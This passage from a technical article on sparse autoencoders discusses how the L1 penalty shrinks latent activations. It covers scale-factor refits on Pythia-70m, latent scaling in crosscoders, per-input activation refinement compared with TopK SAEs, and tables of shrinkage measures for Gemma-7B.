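Only the joint factors restore both activations to 2. At a cosine of 0.5, the one-latent formula would raise both to 3 and make the reconstruction 50% too long. At −0.5, it corrects too little, returning a factor of almost 1 for latents whose activations are less than half their true strength.

### The factor that the penalty implies

For an SAE whose training has converged, the factor with the other latents at their trained sizes follows from the loss. The rescaling argument that gave γ for a converged SAE also applies to each latent separately, and yields

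$$\mathbb{E}\big[f_i\, u_i\cdot(x - \hat{x})\big] = \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\mathbb{E}[f_i]$$

The corresponding scale factor is

$$s_i = 1 + \frac{\lambda}{2}\cdot\frac{\mathbb{E}[f_i]}{\mathbb{E}[f_i^2]}$$

Tokens on which the latent is off add nothing to either average, so the scale factor does not depend on how often the latent fires. If the latent always fires at the same activation $a$, the factor is $(a + \lambda/2)/a$, which exactly undoes the constant subtraction if the latent does not overlap with others.

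Without a penalty, the factor is 1, and setting every factor to 1 also solves the joint equations. On an SAE's training data, the refit therefore measures only the penalty's effect on activation sizes, even if the dictionary is missing concepts. As with γ, a converged TopK or Gated SAE should need almost no correction.

### The Pythia-70m experiment

Wright and Sharkey trained six SAEs, one on the residual stream after each layer of Pythia-70m, each with 2,048 latents and an L1 coefficient of $c = 0.002$. They made six passes over 100 million tokens of OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. The trained SAEs had between 13 and 81 active latents per token.

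For the refit they removed the penalty and trained on 100 million tokens from the same collection. Besides the scale factors alone, they tried versions that also trained other parts of the SAE:

| Variant | Parameters trained | Sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | Scale factors | Unchanged |
| Unrotated Decoder | Scale factors, decoder bias | Unchanged |
| Decoder | Scale factors, decoder directions and bias | Unchanged |
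| Unrotated Encoder | Scale factors, encoder bias | Mostly lost |
| Encoder | Scale factors, encoder weights and bias | Mostly lost |
| Unrotated All | Scale factors, encoder bias, decoder bias | Mostly lost |

As a control, Wright and Sharkey also continued the original training, with the penalty, for the same number of tokens. Most variants converged within 20 to 30 million tokens. Wright and Sharkey recommended longer runs for studying very rare latents, which receive few updates.

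Every variant that trained any part of the encoder, even the bias alone, made many more latents fire. An extra active latent can often reduce squared error slightly, and without the penalty nothing discourages it from firing. The bias that subtracts 0.512 from each activation also keeps the latent off on readings below 0.512. Raising the bias to zero would restore the correct activation for a real concept, but the latent would then also fire on every small positive reading from other concepts.

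With the encoder frozen, refitting made the latents' activations larger without changing when they fired. On average across the six layers, training only the scale factors reduced MSE by 6.0% and closed 15.6% of the perplexity gap between the original language model and the model running on SAE reconstructions. Training the decoder bias as well raised these averages only slightly, to 6.1% and 16.2%. The full Decoder variant reached 8.8% and 24.1%, so the scale factors alone achieved about two thirds of its improvement. The control improved by only 0.2% and 0.5%, so extra training explains little of the gains.

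The layer-by-layer results for the Decoder variant vary a good deal:

| Layer | Norm ratio before | Norm ratio after | MSE reduction | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Gap closed (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.887 | 0.977 | 3% | 93.8 | 78.8 | 27% |
| 2 | 0.868 | 0.948 | 5% | 76.2 | 69.5 | 17% |
| 3 | 0.845 | 0.931 | 12% | 85.3 | 75.2 | 21% |
| 4 | 0.861 | 0.923 | 10% | 85.1 | 75.7 | 20% |
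| 5 | 0.868 | 0.929 | 10% | 67.6 | 61.8 | 19% |
| 6 | 0.995 | 1.001 | 12% | 73.2 | 61.3 | 34% |

The last column uses a rounded perplexity of 38 for the unmodified model, so its entries average slightly less than the published 24.1%. Even after the refit, inserting an SAE at any layer raised perplexity above 60.

In layer 1 the refit removed only 3% of the squared error but more than a quarter of the perplexity gap. The difference is partly because perplexity gives extra weight to improvements when the loss is high. On average, the Decoder variant closed about 18% of the gap in cross-entropy loss, which is still twice the MSE reduction. The language model therefore seems to be more sensitive to shrinkage than to an average reconstruction error of the same size.

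*Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) adopted the method soon afterwards. It trained SAEs with 24,576 latents on the attention outputs and residual stream of GPT-2 Small, and traced how latents in different layers affect one another. Before tracing these effects, it trained the decoder and a scale factor for each latent on squared error alone, with the encoder fixed, citing the predicted loss of $cd/2$ as the reason. Before this refit, however, it discarded every latent whose activation never reached 1, so it may have lost the chance to correct some latents that were weak only because of the penalty.

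### The shortfall that remains after refitting

In the first five layers, the refitted reconstructions were still 2% to 8% shorter than the inputs on average. Errors in direction alone could explain this. In layer 4, the ratio of reconstruction length to input length was 0.923, which an SAE with no overall scale error would have if its squared error were $1 - 0.923^2$, or 15% of the input energy. The same calculation gives 5% for layer 1 and between 10% and 14% for layers 2, 3 and 5. These figures are rough because the calculation assumes the ratio was computed from average energies, while Wright and Sharkey averaged it over tokens.

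Concepts that have no latent and latents that failed to fire would both contribute to this remaining error. Changing a latent's scale factor or decoder direction has no effect on tokens where the latent is off. The error can also include activations that are too large on some tokens and too small on others, because a single factor per latent cannot correct both.

The last layer shows that the norm ratio can be misleading. Its reconstructions were 99.5% as long as the inputs before any correction, which suggests almost no shrinkage, yet the Decoder variant reduced its MSE by 12% and closed a larger share of its perplexity gap than in any other layer. The decoder bias may have supplied length that the latents lacked, or opposite errors in different latents may have cancelled out. Some of the improvement may also have come from better directions. The refitted ratio of 1.001 also suggests that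 the token average is unreliable here, since the energy version of the ratio cannot exceed 1 once the overall scale is optimal.

### Scaling up is not the same as adding back

The penalty lowers an activation by a roughly constant amount, whereas a scale factor changes it in proportion to its size. A single scale factor can therefore fully correct the shrinkage only for a latent that always fires at the same strength.

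Suppose a concept has strength 1 on half of the tokens where it appears and strength 3 on the other half, and the SAE reports 0.5 and 2.5. The best multiplier is

$$s = \frac{0.5\times 1 + 2.5\times 3}{0.5^2 + 2.5^2} = \frac{8}{6.5} = 1.231$$

The corrected activations are 0.615 and 3.077. The weaker one is still well short of 1, and the stronger one is now slightly too large. Their total squared error falls from 0.5 to 0.154, a reduction of 69%. Adding 0.5 to each activation would remove the error.

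In general, if a latent loses the same amount every time it fires, the best multiplier removes a share of the resulting squared error equal to

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[f_i \mid f_i > 0]^2}{\mathbb{E}[f_i^2 \mid f_i > 0]}$$

where the averages cover only the tokens on which the latent is active. For a latent with very steady activations the share is close to 1. If the standard deviation of its activations equals their mean, the share is one half. Gains from scale factors alone therefore understate how much error the penalty caused, and the understatement is worst for latents whose activations vary widely.

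A shift should apply only where the latent is already on, because otherwise it would destroy sparsity, as a higher encoder bias would. Even then, at the Pythia-70m settings, it would raise a faint activation of 0.01, which may be only interference, to 0.522, while a multiplier would leave it faint. Latents also don't all lose exactly $cd/2$, because overlap changes the amount. It is safer to fit the shift to data, as Rajamanoharan and colleagues did when they tested a rescale and a shift together on the small model GELU-1L.

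### Testing the constant-subtraction prediction

If every latent loses the same amount, weak latents should need the largest scale factors, and how often a latent fires should make no difference. Wright and Sharkey checked both predictions on layer 5 with the factors from the Decoder variant. They left out latents that almost never fire, which the refit had hardly changed. They also looked at the additive change (the increase in each latent's average activation), which the calculation predicts is the same for strong and weak latents.

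| Quantity | Correlation with log strength | Correlation with log frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Scale factor | −0.710 | 0.786 |
| Scale factor, with the other variable held constant | −0.501 | 0.652 |
| Additive change | −0.078 | 0.569 |
| Additive change, with the other variable held constant | 0.378 | 0.646 |

The results fit the prediction about strength fairly well. Weak latents received larger factors, and the additive change was almost unrelated to strength. The second result is stronger evidence, because many kinds of error would give weak latents larger factors, but few would add the same amount to weak and strong latents.

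However, the near-zero correlation partly reflects two offsetting effects. The table's figures imply a correlation of about −0.58 between log strength and log frequency, so the strong latents in this SAE tended to be rare. Among latents of equal frequency, the stronger ones gained more from the refit, which a constant loss does not predict.

More surprisingly, the scale factor correlated more strongly with activation frequency than with activation strength, and most of that correlation remained with strength held constant. Wright and Sharkey concluded that the penalty mainly suppresses latents that activate often but weakly. They did not identify a mechanism for the frequency effect, and several are possible.

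Variation in activation size might explain part of it. When every activation of a latent loses the same amount, the best multiplier raises the average activation by that amount times the share in the previous formula. A latent whose activations vary less therefore gets a larger factor than a more variable one with the same average activation. If the frequent latents in this SAE also varied less, they would have received larger factors even if the penalty had not shrunk them more. The same could be true of strong latents, which would help to explain the correlation of 0.378.

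The decoder bias is another candidate, since it can supply part of the contribution a very frequently firing latent makes to the reconstruction. This effect is too small to matter for most latents here. An average latent in layer 5 fired on about 2.4% of tokens, and at that frequency the bias increases the loss by only 2.5%.

The fitting procedure may also have contributed. Gradient descent updates a rare latent's factor less often, so some of these factors may have stayed too close to their starting value. Solving the least-squares equations directly would avoid this problem. The Decoder variant also changed the decoder directions, and it rotated frequent, weak latents the most. The average cosine between old and new directions was 0.983, or about 11 degrees. A factor fitted alongside a new direction reflects the change in direction as well as how far the old activation fell short, so it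 would be useful to repeat the test with the Scale variant.

### Regression dilution

Wright and Sharkey also described a cause of low activations that has nothing to do with the penalty. Regression dilution is the weakening of a fitted slope when the variable used for prediction contains random error. If a study relates disease risk to blood pressure and measures each patient's pressure only once, the day-to-day fluctuations make the relationship look flatter than it is. As *Reflection on modern methods* sets out for medical studies, the observed slope is the true slope multiplied by

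$$\frac{\sigma_X^2}{\sigma_X^2 + \sigma_\epsilon^2}$$

where $\sigma_X^2$ is the variance of the true values and $\sigma_\epsilon^2$ is the variance of the measurement error. This fraction, called the reliability ratio in *Regression dilution bias*, is always between 0 and 1. With a true variance of 4 and an error variance of 1, the observed slope is 80% of the true one.

An SAE's encoder similarly estimates a concept's strength from an input that also contains other concepts, some of which point partly in the same direction. Training lowers the latent's activation to reduce the squared error from this interference. Wright and Sharkey expected this effect to be largest for rare concepts, because a larger share of their latents' activations would be accidental.

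Suppose a latent's concept has strength 2 and appears on 4 tokens in every thousand. Interference also makes the latent fire on one other token per thousand, where the correct activation would be zero, and the encoder cannot distinguish the five tokens. With no penalty, the activation that minimises squared error is $0.8 \times 2 = 1.6$. If the concept appeared on only one token in a thousand, half of the activations would be accidental and the best activation would be 1.

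The refit can't detect this loss. The SAE already outputs the activation with the lowest average squared error, so the fitted scale factor is 1 even though every genuine activation is 20% too small. With an L1 penalty at the Pythia-70m settings, the activation falls further, to 1.088. The refit then gives a factor of 1.47, which brings the activation back to 1.6 rather than the true value of 2. It detects the 0.512 of the shortfall caused by the penalty but misses the 0.4 caused by interference, out of a total of 0.912.

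Training a better encoder could remove the interference, but a multiplier after the encoder can't distinguish real activations from accidental ones. Wright and Sharkey therefore still expected no relationship between frequency and the fitted factors. Regression dilution doesn't explain the relationship they found, either. In the example, the rarer concept's latent would activate at only 0.488 under the penalty and need a factor of 2.05 to return to 1. Rare latents would then have the larger factors, but in Pythia-70m frequent latents had the larger factors.

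### Latent scaling in crosscoders

A related method looks for shrinkage all the way to zero. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) used it in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* to find out which concepts a language model acquires when fine-tuned for conversation. They started with the crosscoder, an SAE variant that encodes two models' activations together. Each latent has a single activation $f_j$ but two decoder directions, $d_j^{\text{base}}$ for the original model and $d_j^{\text{chat}}$ for the fine-tuned one. A base direction with near-zero length suggests that the concept exists only in the chat model.

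The L1 penalty makes this conclusion unsafe. A crosscoder latent has one decoder direction for each model, and these can have any length. The penalty multiplies each activation by the sum of the two lengths, so it acts separately on the latent's contribution to each model. Suppose it takes 0.5 from each contribution, and a concept has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model. The chat contribution falls to 0.5 and the base contribution to zero, which Minder and colleagues call complete shrinkage. The concept is still present in the base model, but in the crosscoder it looks like a product of fine-tuning.

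Their test, latent scaling, takes its inspiration from Wright and Sharkey's refit. It asks how large a multiple of the latent's chat contribution best fits the base model's activations $h^{\text{base}}$:

$$\beta_j^{\text{base}} = \underset{\beta}{\arg\min}\;\sum_{n} \big\lVert \beta f_j(x_n)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} - h^{\text{base}}(x_n) \big\rVert_2^2$$

This fit includes only one latent. Fitting the chat model's activations gives a corresponding $\beta_j^{\text{chat}}$, and the ratio of the two should be near 0 for a concept specific to the chat model and near 1 for one that both models share equally. In a simplified case where the latent is either on or off, Minder and colleagues show that $\beta$ equals the concept's strength in the target activations times the probability that the concept is present when the latent fires. $\beta$ can therefore be low because the concept is weak or because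 the latent often fires without it, much as in regression dilution.

A high ratio can come from complete shrinkage or from what Minder and colleagues call latent decoupling, where other latents in the crosscoder already reconstruct the concept for the base model. To separate the two, they repeat the fit on the part of each model's activation that the other latents leave unexplained. The resulting error ratio is high when the concept is present in the base model and no other latent accounts for it. A parallel ratio, from a fit to the crosscoder's reconstructions, detects decoupling.

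In the example above, the unexplained parts have strengths of 0.4 and 1, and the latent's chat contribution is 0.5. The fitted multiples are therefore 0.8 and 2, and the error ratio is 0.4, which matches the concept's relative strength in the two models. Shrinkage of the chat contribution cancels out because it raises both multiples by the same factor. The ratio therefore detects a missing contribution to the base model but doesn't measure ordinary shrinkage of the latent.

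Minder and colleagues trained crosscoders with 73,728 latents on layer 13 of the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. The crosscoder trained with an L1 penalty had 3,176 latents whose base direction was short enough to count as chat-only. Some of these had error ratios of up to about 0.5, above the paper's limit of 0.2 for a chat-specific concept. A BatchTopK crosscoder with about the same number of active latents had only 134 chat-only latents, and their error ratios were almost zero. An independently trained L1 crosscoder with 16,384 latents had even higher error ratios among its chat-only latents.

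The paper also counts false chat-only latents, defined as those with an overall ratio above 0.6. In Gemma 2 2B, these made up 67% of the L1 crosscoder's chat-only latents, compared with one latent in 134 for BatchTopK. Across five pairs of models, the L1 figure ranged from 49.5% to 98.3%. These percentages combine complete shrinkage with decoupling, so they do not estimate how often the penalty erased a contribution. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), which presents a later method for comparing models before and after fine-tuning, cites both problems as the reason for using BatchTopK instead of an L1 penalty.

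Minder and colleagues also tested whether the ratios pick out latents that matter to the model's behaviour. They added the contributions of selected latents to the base model's activations and ran the result through the chat model's later layers. For the L1 crosscoder, the half of the chat-only latents with the lowest error and reconstruction ratios brought the output closer to that of the real chat model than the other half did. Selecting latents by the lengths of their decoder directions did not work.

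The same study also bears on the unexplained frequency effect in Pythia-70m. In the L1 crosscoder, the error ratio had a rank correlation of 0.83 with how often a latent fired, while the BatchTopK crosscoder showed no such correlation. This suggests that frequent latents may lose more of their activation under an L1 penalty. The evidence is indirect, because an error ratio compares two models, while a scale factor measures activation size in one.

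## Re-solving the activations input by input

Activation refinement finds the best activations separately for each input, so it can correct a constant reduction in activation or an error that varies from token to token, which a single scale factor per latent cannot. Gao and colleagues used it to test whether TopK SAEs avoid shrinkage, and Bal repeated their test on artificial data in July 2026. Refinement also corrects errors that the L1 penalty did not cause, and these need to be separated from shrinkage.

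### The procedure

For one input $x$, the steps are:

1. Run the encoder and record the support $S$, the set of latents with activations above zero.
2. Freeze the support, the decoder directions and the decoder bias.
3. Find the activations $a_i$ that minimise the squared error, with no sparsity penalty and no negative values:

$$\min_{a_i \ge 0}\; \Big\lVert x - b_{\text{dec}} - \sum_{i \in S} a_i u_i \Big\rVert_2^2$$

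4. For every latent in the support, subtract the encoder's activation from the refined one to get $a_i - f_i(x)$.

The average of these differences over many inputs is the estimate of shrinkage. If it is positive, the encoder's activations were on average too small for the dictionary.

Gao and colleagues solve step 3 by projected gradient descent. Each iteration moves the activations a small step in the direction that lowers the squared error fastest, then sets any negative values to zero. The problem is convex, so the descent can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. An active latent can fall to zero, but latents that were inactive at the start stay inactive. Inference-time optimisation, a related method, also chooses again which latents are active. The idea is older than SAEs, and Gao and colleagues cite the dictionary-learning algorithm k-SVD and the relaxed Lasso among its forerunners.

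In the earlier example of a concept with strength 1 on some tokens and 3 on others, no single multiplier could correct both activations, but refinement returns exactly 1 and 3. However, refinement fits many more values. An SAE with 32,768 latents has 32,768 scale factors, whereas refining a million tokens with 50 active latents each means fitting 50 million activations. Fitting that many values lowers the squared error for almost any SAE, shrunken or not, so the evidence for shrinkage is an average increase in the activations, not a lower error.

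The measured shrinkage also depends on the averaging method. Suppose two activations of 0.088 and 4.488 rise to 0.6 and 5. The average increase is 0.512, and the total rises by 22%. But the average percentage increase is 297%, because the smaller activation rises by 582% and the larger by 11%. Percentages also depend on the baseline. If refinement raises the total by 22%, the original total was 18% below the refined one.

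### The correction that the penalty implies

If the encoder solved the penalised problem exactly, the refinement would follow from the loss. Put the active decoder directions side by side as the columns of a matrix $U_S$, and let $G = U_S^\top U_S$. This overlap matrix, which statisticians call a Gram matrix, has ones on its diagonal and the cosines between active directions everywhere else. Setting the derivatives of the squared error to zero gives the refined activations, provided that none of them hits the limit at zero:

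$$G a = U_S^\top (x - b_{\text{dec}})$$

The L1 penalty adds $\lambda$ to the derivative for each active latent, so the penalised activations satisfy

$$G f = U_S^\top (x - b_{\text{dec}}) - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\mathbf{1}$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. Subtracting the second equation from the first leaves

$$a - f = \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\, G^{-1}\mathbf{1}$$

The input has dropped out, so the correction depends only on which latents are active and how their directions overlap. For two latents with cosine $\rho$, it is $(\lambda/2)/(1+\rho)$ each, as in the earlier calculation. If $k$ latents all have the same cosine $\rho$ with one another, each is short by $(\lambda/2)/(1 + (k-1)\rho)$. Even slight overlaps then add up when many latents are active. The Pythia-70m settings, where $\lambda/2 = 0.512$, give these corrections:

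| Active latents | Correction |
|---|---|
| One | 0.512 |
| Two, cosine 0.5 | 0.341 each |
| Two, cosine −0.5 | 1.024 each |
| Twenty, all cosines 0.1 | 0.177 each |
| Three: the middle one has cosine 0.6 with each outer one, and the outer ones are perpendicular | 0.731 for the outer two, −0.366 for the middle one |

In the last case the penalty has made one activation too large. The middle direction partly overlaps with both of its neighbours, so raising its activation and lowering theirs reduces the sum of the activations with little loss of accuracy. A latent's activation can therefore fall under refinement even when the penalty has caused shrinkage. The total correction on an input is $(\lambda/2)\,\mathbf{1}^\top G^{-1}\mathbf{1}$, which is always positive if the active directions are linearly independent. If an SAE solved the penalised problem exactly, the average correction would then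 be upward on every input, which is a good reason to measure shrinkage by the average.

When active directions nearly coincide, the individual refined values become unreliable. Suppose two active latents have a cosine of 0.9, and the input contains a stray component of length 0.224 along the difference between their directions. Refinement then raises one activation by 0.5 and lowers the other by 0.5, which makes both inaccurate but leaves their average unchanged. On Pythia-70m, *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* reports a median condition number above $10^{13}$ for SAEs trained with an elastic net, which adds a penalty on squared activations to the L1 penalty. The condition number is the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of the overlap matrix, and at that level the data barely determine how the activations divide among the latents. If more latents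 are active than the input has dimensions, the overlap matrix has no inverse and many sets of activations may fit equally well.

### The first test on language models

Gao and colleagues refined the activations of TopK SAEs and of ordinary L1 SAEs, which they label ReLU. Refinement tended to raise the activations in the ReLU SAEs, while the changes in the TopK SAEs were smaller and showed no tendency in either direction. They took this as evidence that TopK SAEs don't suffer from shrinkage.

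They trained their SAEs on the residual streams of GPT-2 small, at layer 8 of 12, and of models in the GPT-4 family, five sixths of the way through the network. They do not say which of these models they used for the refinement test. They note in general that each result in the paper either looked similar on GPT-2 small and the GPT-4 models or came from only one of these groups.

The published evidence for the upward shift is a histogram. In the version that Gao and colleagues presented at a conference in 2025, the horizontal axis runs from −3 to 3 in units of activation, and the text gives neither an average nor a percentage. The test therefore shows the direction of the bias in these ReLU SAEs but not its size relative to the activations.

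Refinement also lowered the reconstruction error of both designs, but it closed only part of the gap between them. Because refinement has already made the sizes of the active latents as good as the dictionary allows, the remaining gap must come from the directions the SAEs learned or from which latents they activated.

### The 2026 audit

Bal's version gives the missing percentages, but for a very small artificial model that compresses 32 features into 8 dimensions. Each feature is absent from an input with probability 0.95, and otherwise has a strength drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Training gives more weight to some features than to others, and the model drops the 10 least important and represents the other 22.

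Bal trained SAEs with 128 latents on the 8-dimensional vectors and compared two with about four active latents per input. One used an L1 penalty with $\lambda = 0.1$ and the other was a TopK SAE with $k = 4$. On 5,000 held-out vectors, refinement had these effects:

| SAE | Active latents per input | Improvement in MSE | Average change in active magnitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 4.23 | 91.2% | +22.5% |
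| TopK | 4.00 | 64.8% | −0.05% |

Bal describes the first figure as 91.2% of the L1 SAE's "reconstruction gap", without defining the gap. The phrase most naturally means that refinement removed 91.2% of the L1 SAE's own squared error, because the 64.8% for the TopK SAE would make no sense if the gap were the one between the L1 and TopK SAEs that Gao and colleagues discuss.

On this interpretation, the L1 SAE has the lower error after refinement. Before refinement, the average errors over three training runs were 0.0143 for L1 and 0.0106 for TopK. Cutting them by 91.2% and 64.8%, respectively, would leave about 0.0013 and 0.0037. These figures are rough because the refinement results may come from a single run, but they suggest the opposite of Gao and colleagues' finding that refined ReLU SAEs still did worse than TopK SAEs.

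The small number of dimensions is a likely reason. Four freely adjustable activations can remove any error that lies in the four-dimensional space their directions span. In 8 dimensions, about half of a randomly oriented error would lie in that space. In GPT-2 small, which has 768 dimensions, 100 active latents would remove only about 13% of such an error. The TopK SAE's 64.8% improvement is much less surprising than it would be in a language model, and neither percentage can be used to predict what refinement would recover there. Bal likewise treats every absolute number in the audit as a calibration point for an easy case.

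The change of +22.5% is better evidence of shrinkage, and the size of the L1 SAE's error is consistent with it. Here $\lambda/2$ is 0.05, and an average of 4.4 latents are active over the three runs. If their directions were perpendicular, the penalty alone would give a squared error of $4.4 \times 0.05^2 = 0.011$, about three quarters of the total. But 128 directions can't all be perpendicular in 8 dimensions, and positive overlaps would reduce the figure, so this is only a check that the penalty is large enough to explain most of the error.

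It is less clear how the refined activations relate to the true strengths of the features. An average input contains only 1.1 of the 22 represented features, yet both SAEs activate about four latents, so some latents must be sharing a feature or fitting something else. The L1 SAEs also had a closely matching direction for only 77% of the represented features, compared with 100% for TopK. Bal generated the data, so the true strengths are available, and comparing the refined activations with them would be more informative than measuring the change from the SAE's original output.

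### Encoder error that has nothing to do with the penalty

The TopK SAE had no penalty, but refinement still removed most of its error. Bal attributes this to training not having solved exactly for the best activations. A more basic limitation is that an SAE's encoder makes a single linear pass over the input and applies a simple nonlinearity.

*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) studies the difference between the activations such an encoder outputs and the best ones available, which it calls the amortisation gap. The authors prove that when inputs mix a few active sources from a set larger than the number of dimensions, an encoder of this form cannot recover the sources for every input, even where a slower algorithm could. The encoder computes one reading per latent from a vector with fewer entries than there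 are latents, so the readings can't vary independently, and a fixed nonlinearity can't fully correct this. The proof applies whether or not training includes a penalty.

Their experiments show the limitation in practice. In one, they mixed 16 sources, 3 of them active at a time, into 8 dimensions, gave the networks the correct dictionary, and trained only the encoders, on squared error alone. Activations from an encoder with an extra hidden layer had a nearly 10% higher correlation with the true ones than the ordinary SAE's did. The ordinary encoder therefore gets the pattern of activations wrong. Correlation doesn't depend on scale, so halving every activation would leave this score unchanged, and the experiment can't show whether the ordinary encoder also makes activations too small.

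O'Neill and colleagues also trained two networks on layer 9 of GPT-2 small, both with 16,896 latents and the same L1 coefficient. The standard SAE had a normalised error of 0.061 with 35.7 active latents per token, while the one with the extra hidden layer had an error of 0.055 with 31.1 active latents. Since the penalty was the same, it can't explain the difference by itself, but the networks also learned different dictionaries. *Feature Starvation* adds that when the active directions are nearly linearly dependent, a small change in the input can greatly change the penalised solution, which makes that solution harder for a shallow encoder to learn.

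Refinement corrects encoder error along with shrinkage, and nothing in a single refined activation distinguishes the two. The average can, because training adjusts the encoder's bias. Raising latent $i$'s bias slightly raises its activation by the same amount on every input where it is active. When training has converged, no such change lowers the loss, and therefore

$$\mathbb{E}\big[u_i \cdot (x - \hat{x}) \;\big|\; f_i > 0\big] = \frac{\lambda}{2}$$

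If the active directions are perpendicular, the quantity inside the average is the correction that refinement makes to latent $i$, as long as the refined activation stays above zero. The correction then averages exactly $\lambda/2$, no matter how poor the encoder is, or zero in an SAE without a penalty. If the directions overlap, these values are only approximate, because the overlap matrix differs between inputs. For an encoder with no bias of its own, such as Gao and colleagues' TopK encoder, a similar argument holds for an average weighted by activation.

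In the earlier example of regression dilution, a latent fires on four tokens where its concept has strength 2 and on a fifth by accident. Without a penalty, it outputs 1.6 on all five. If the other active latents account for the interfering concept, refinement raises four activations by 0.4 and lowers the fifth by 1.6, so the average change is zero. With the penalty, the latent outputs 1.088, and refinement raises four activations by 0.912 and lowers the fifth by 1.088. The average change is now 0.512, which is the amount by which the penalty lowered the output, even though refinement corrected both kinds of error on each token.

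### Active latents that absorb missing ones

The average can accurately measure the penalty's effect even when the refined activations themselves are wrong. Suppose an input contains one concept of strength 2 and another of strength 0.3, and their directions have a cosine of 0.5. At the Pythia-70m settings, an exact solution of the penalised problem leaves the second latent off and gives the first an activation of 1.638, which is 0.362 too low. Refinement cannot switch on the second latent, so it raises the first to 2.15 to cover part of the second concept's contribution. The measured correction of 0.512 exceeds the true shortfall of 0.362, so the refined activation is 0.15 too high.

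The same thing happens if the dictionary has no direction for the second concept. If the overlap is larger or the missing concept is stronger, the encoder's activation could already exceed the true strength, and refinement would raise it further. A positive average therefore does not show that the concepts were stronger than their SAE activations.

Missing latents also occur in SAEs trained without a penalty. In Bal's good TopK SAE, 2 of the 22 represented features had an almost perfectly matching decoder direction, but the matching latent never fired when the feature was present on its own. In a later run of the same design, Bal traced such cases to pairs of features that point in opposite directions and share one latent, which can only signal one of them. Refinement can't fix this, because it keeps the latent off and allows no negative activations.

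### How much the TopK control settles

TopK SAEs also have imperfect encoders and missing latents, and they go through the same refinement procedure. If any of these generally pushed activations up, TopK activations should rise on average too. Gao and colleagues found no such bias, and Bal's average change for TopK was within 0.05% of zero. The upward shift in the L1 SAEs is therefore good evidence that the L1 penalty shrinks activations.

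A ratio of sizes would have given a less clean result. *Feature Starvation* reports a shrinkage ratio of 0.954 for a TopK SAE on Pythia-70m with 128 active latents, which looks like almost 5% shrinkage with no penalty to cause it. The same SAE had an explained variance of 0.904. For inputs with a mean of zero, an SAE with that explained variance and no scale error would have a norm ratio of 0.951. The paper's ratio uses L1 norms, so the close agreement may be partly luck, but ordinary reconstruction error could account for all of the apparent shrinkage.

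A TopK SAE's individual activations can be wrong even when their average change is near zero. In Bal's test, refinement removed 64.8% of the TopK SAE's MSE through increases and decreases that cancelled out on average. The 26.4-point gap between this figure and the L1 SAE's 91.2% can't be attributed to the penalty, because each percentage is relative to a different SAE's error. The L1 SAE's encoder may also have been better or worse than the TopK SAE's for reasons unrelated to activation size.

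The rule against negative activations can also create a small upward bias. Suppose two latents are active at 0.1, and the best unconstrained changes are +0.3 and −0.3. The first can rise by 0.3, but the second can fall only by 0.1, so the average change is +0.1 instead of zero. This matters most for SAEs with many faint activations. A TopK SAE keeps only the largest activations on each input and should have fewer faint ones, so the control may understate this bias in an L1 SAE. Repeating the fit without the rule, or leaving out the faintest activations, would show how much the bias contributes.

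The two designs also learn different dictionaries and activate different latents, even at the same L0. During training, the L1 penalty affects both the dictionary and which latents are active, so the average correction in an L1 SAE may include contributions absorbed from latents that the penalty switched off. The overlap formula is a more specific check than the TopK comparison, because anyone with the trained SAE can compute $(\lambda/2)\,G^{-1}\mathbf{1}$ for each input and compare it with the refinement. If the penalty is responsible, the formula and the refinement should agree on average, and inputs whose active latents point partly against one another should need the largest corrections.

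## How large the underestimation is across layers, penalties and widths

Refinement raised the activations of Bal's L1 SAE by nearly a quarter, but that SAE was trained on a tiny artificial model. The largest set of measurements on real language models comes from Rajamanoharan and colleagues, who list γ for 142 SAEs trained with an L1 penalty, 88 on Gemma-7B and 54 on Pythia-2.8B. In 48 of these SAEs, at least 90% of the latents were alive, meaning they still fired on some inputs. All 48 have a γ between 0.720 and 0.983, so their reconstructions were 2% to 28% smaller than the best-fitting size. Many of the other 94 runs had training problems that make γ hard to interpret.

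### What the penalty coefficients mean

The SAEs cover each model's residual stream, MLP outputs and attention outputs. The attention outputs are recorded before the matrix that mixes the heads. Each γ describes the whole reconstruction on held-out text, including the decoder bias, so it may understate how much the latents themselves have shrunk.

In these runs, Rajamanoharan and colleagues divided the squared error by the number of dimensions $d$ and by the average length of the input vectors. Multiplying the whole loss by both gives the penalty in the convention used earlier:

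$$\lambda_{\text{sum}} = \lambda\, d\; \mathbb{E}\lVert x \rVert_2$$

A latent with no interference loses $\lambda d/2$ times the average input length. Gemma-7B's residual stream has 3,072 dimensions, so $\lambda = 7\times10^{-5}$ removes 10.8% of the average input length from each active latent. Its attention outputs have 4,096 dimensions, and the same coefficient removes 14.3%.

*Normalizing Sparse Autoencoders* describes how residual-stream vectors are longer in deeper layers, so a fixed coefficient balances error against sparsity differently in each layer. Dividing by the input length deals with this problem, but the same coefficient still produces very different numbers of active latents (L0) at different sites. It is therefore fairer to compare sites and layers at similar L0.

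The table shows a selection of the L1 runs, with the coefficients multiplied by 100,000. The last three rows are anomalous.

| Model | Site | Layer | λ × 10⁵ | L0 | Latents alive | γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | Residual | 13 | 8 | 17.5 | 98.7% | 0.824 |
| Gemma-7B | Residual | 20 | 12 | 10.4 | 92.5% | 0.773 |
| Gemma-7B | Residual | 20 | 9 | 16.0 | 99.2% | 0.810 |
| Gemma-7B | Residual | 20 | 4 | 46.4 | 99.9% | 0.874 |
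| Gemma-7B | MLP | 20 | 7 | 15.8 | 96.8% | 0.852 |
| Gemma-7B | MLP | 20 | 3 | 56.8 | 96.9% | 0.894 |
| Gemma-7B | Attention | 6 | 7 | 15.4 | 96.8% | 0.720 |
| Gemma-7B | Attention | 13 | 7 | 22.6 | 93.5% | 0.721 |
| Gemma-7B | Attention | 20 | 9 | 10.8 | 79.3% | 0.715 |
| Gemma-7B | Attention | 20 | 7 | 15.9 | 87.5% | 0.755 |
| Gemma-7B | Attention | 20 | 3 | 50.3 | 96.5% | 0.841 |
| Gemma-7B | Attention | 20 | 1 | 329.7 | 78.8% | 0.895 |
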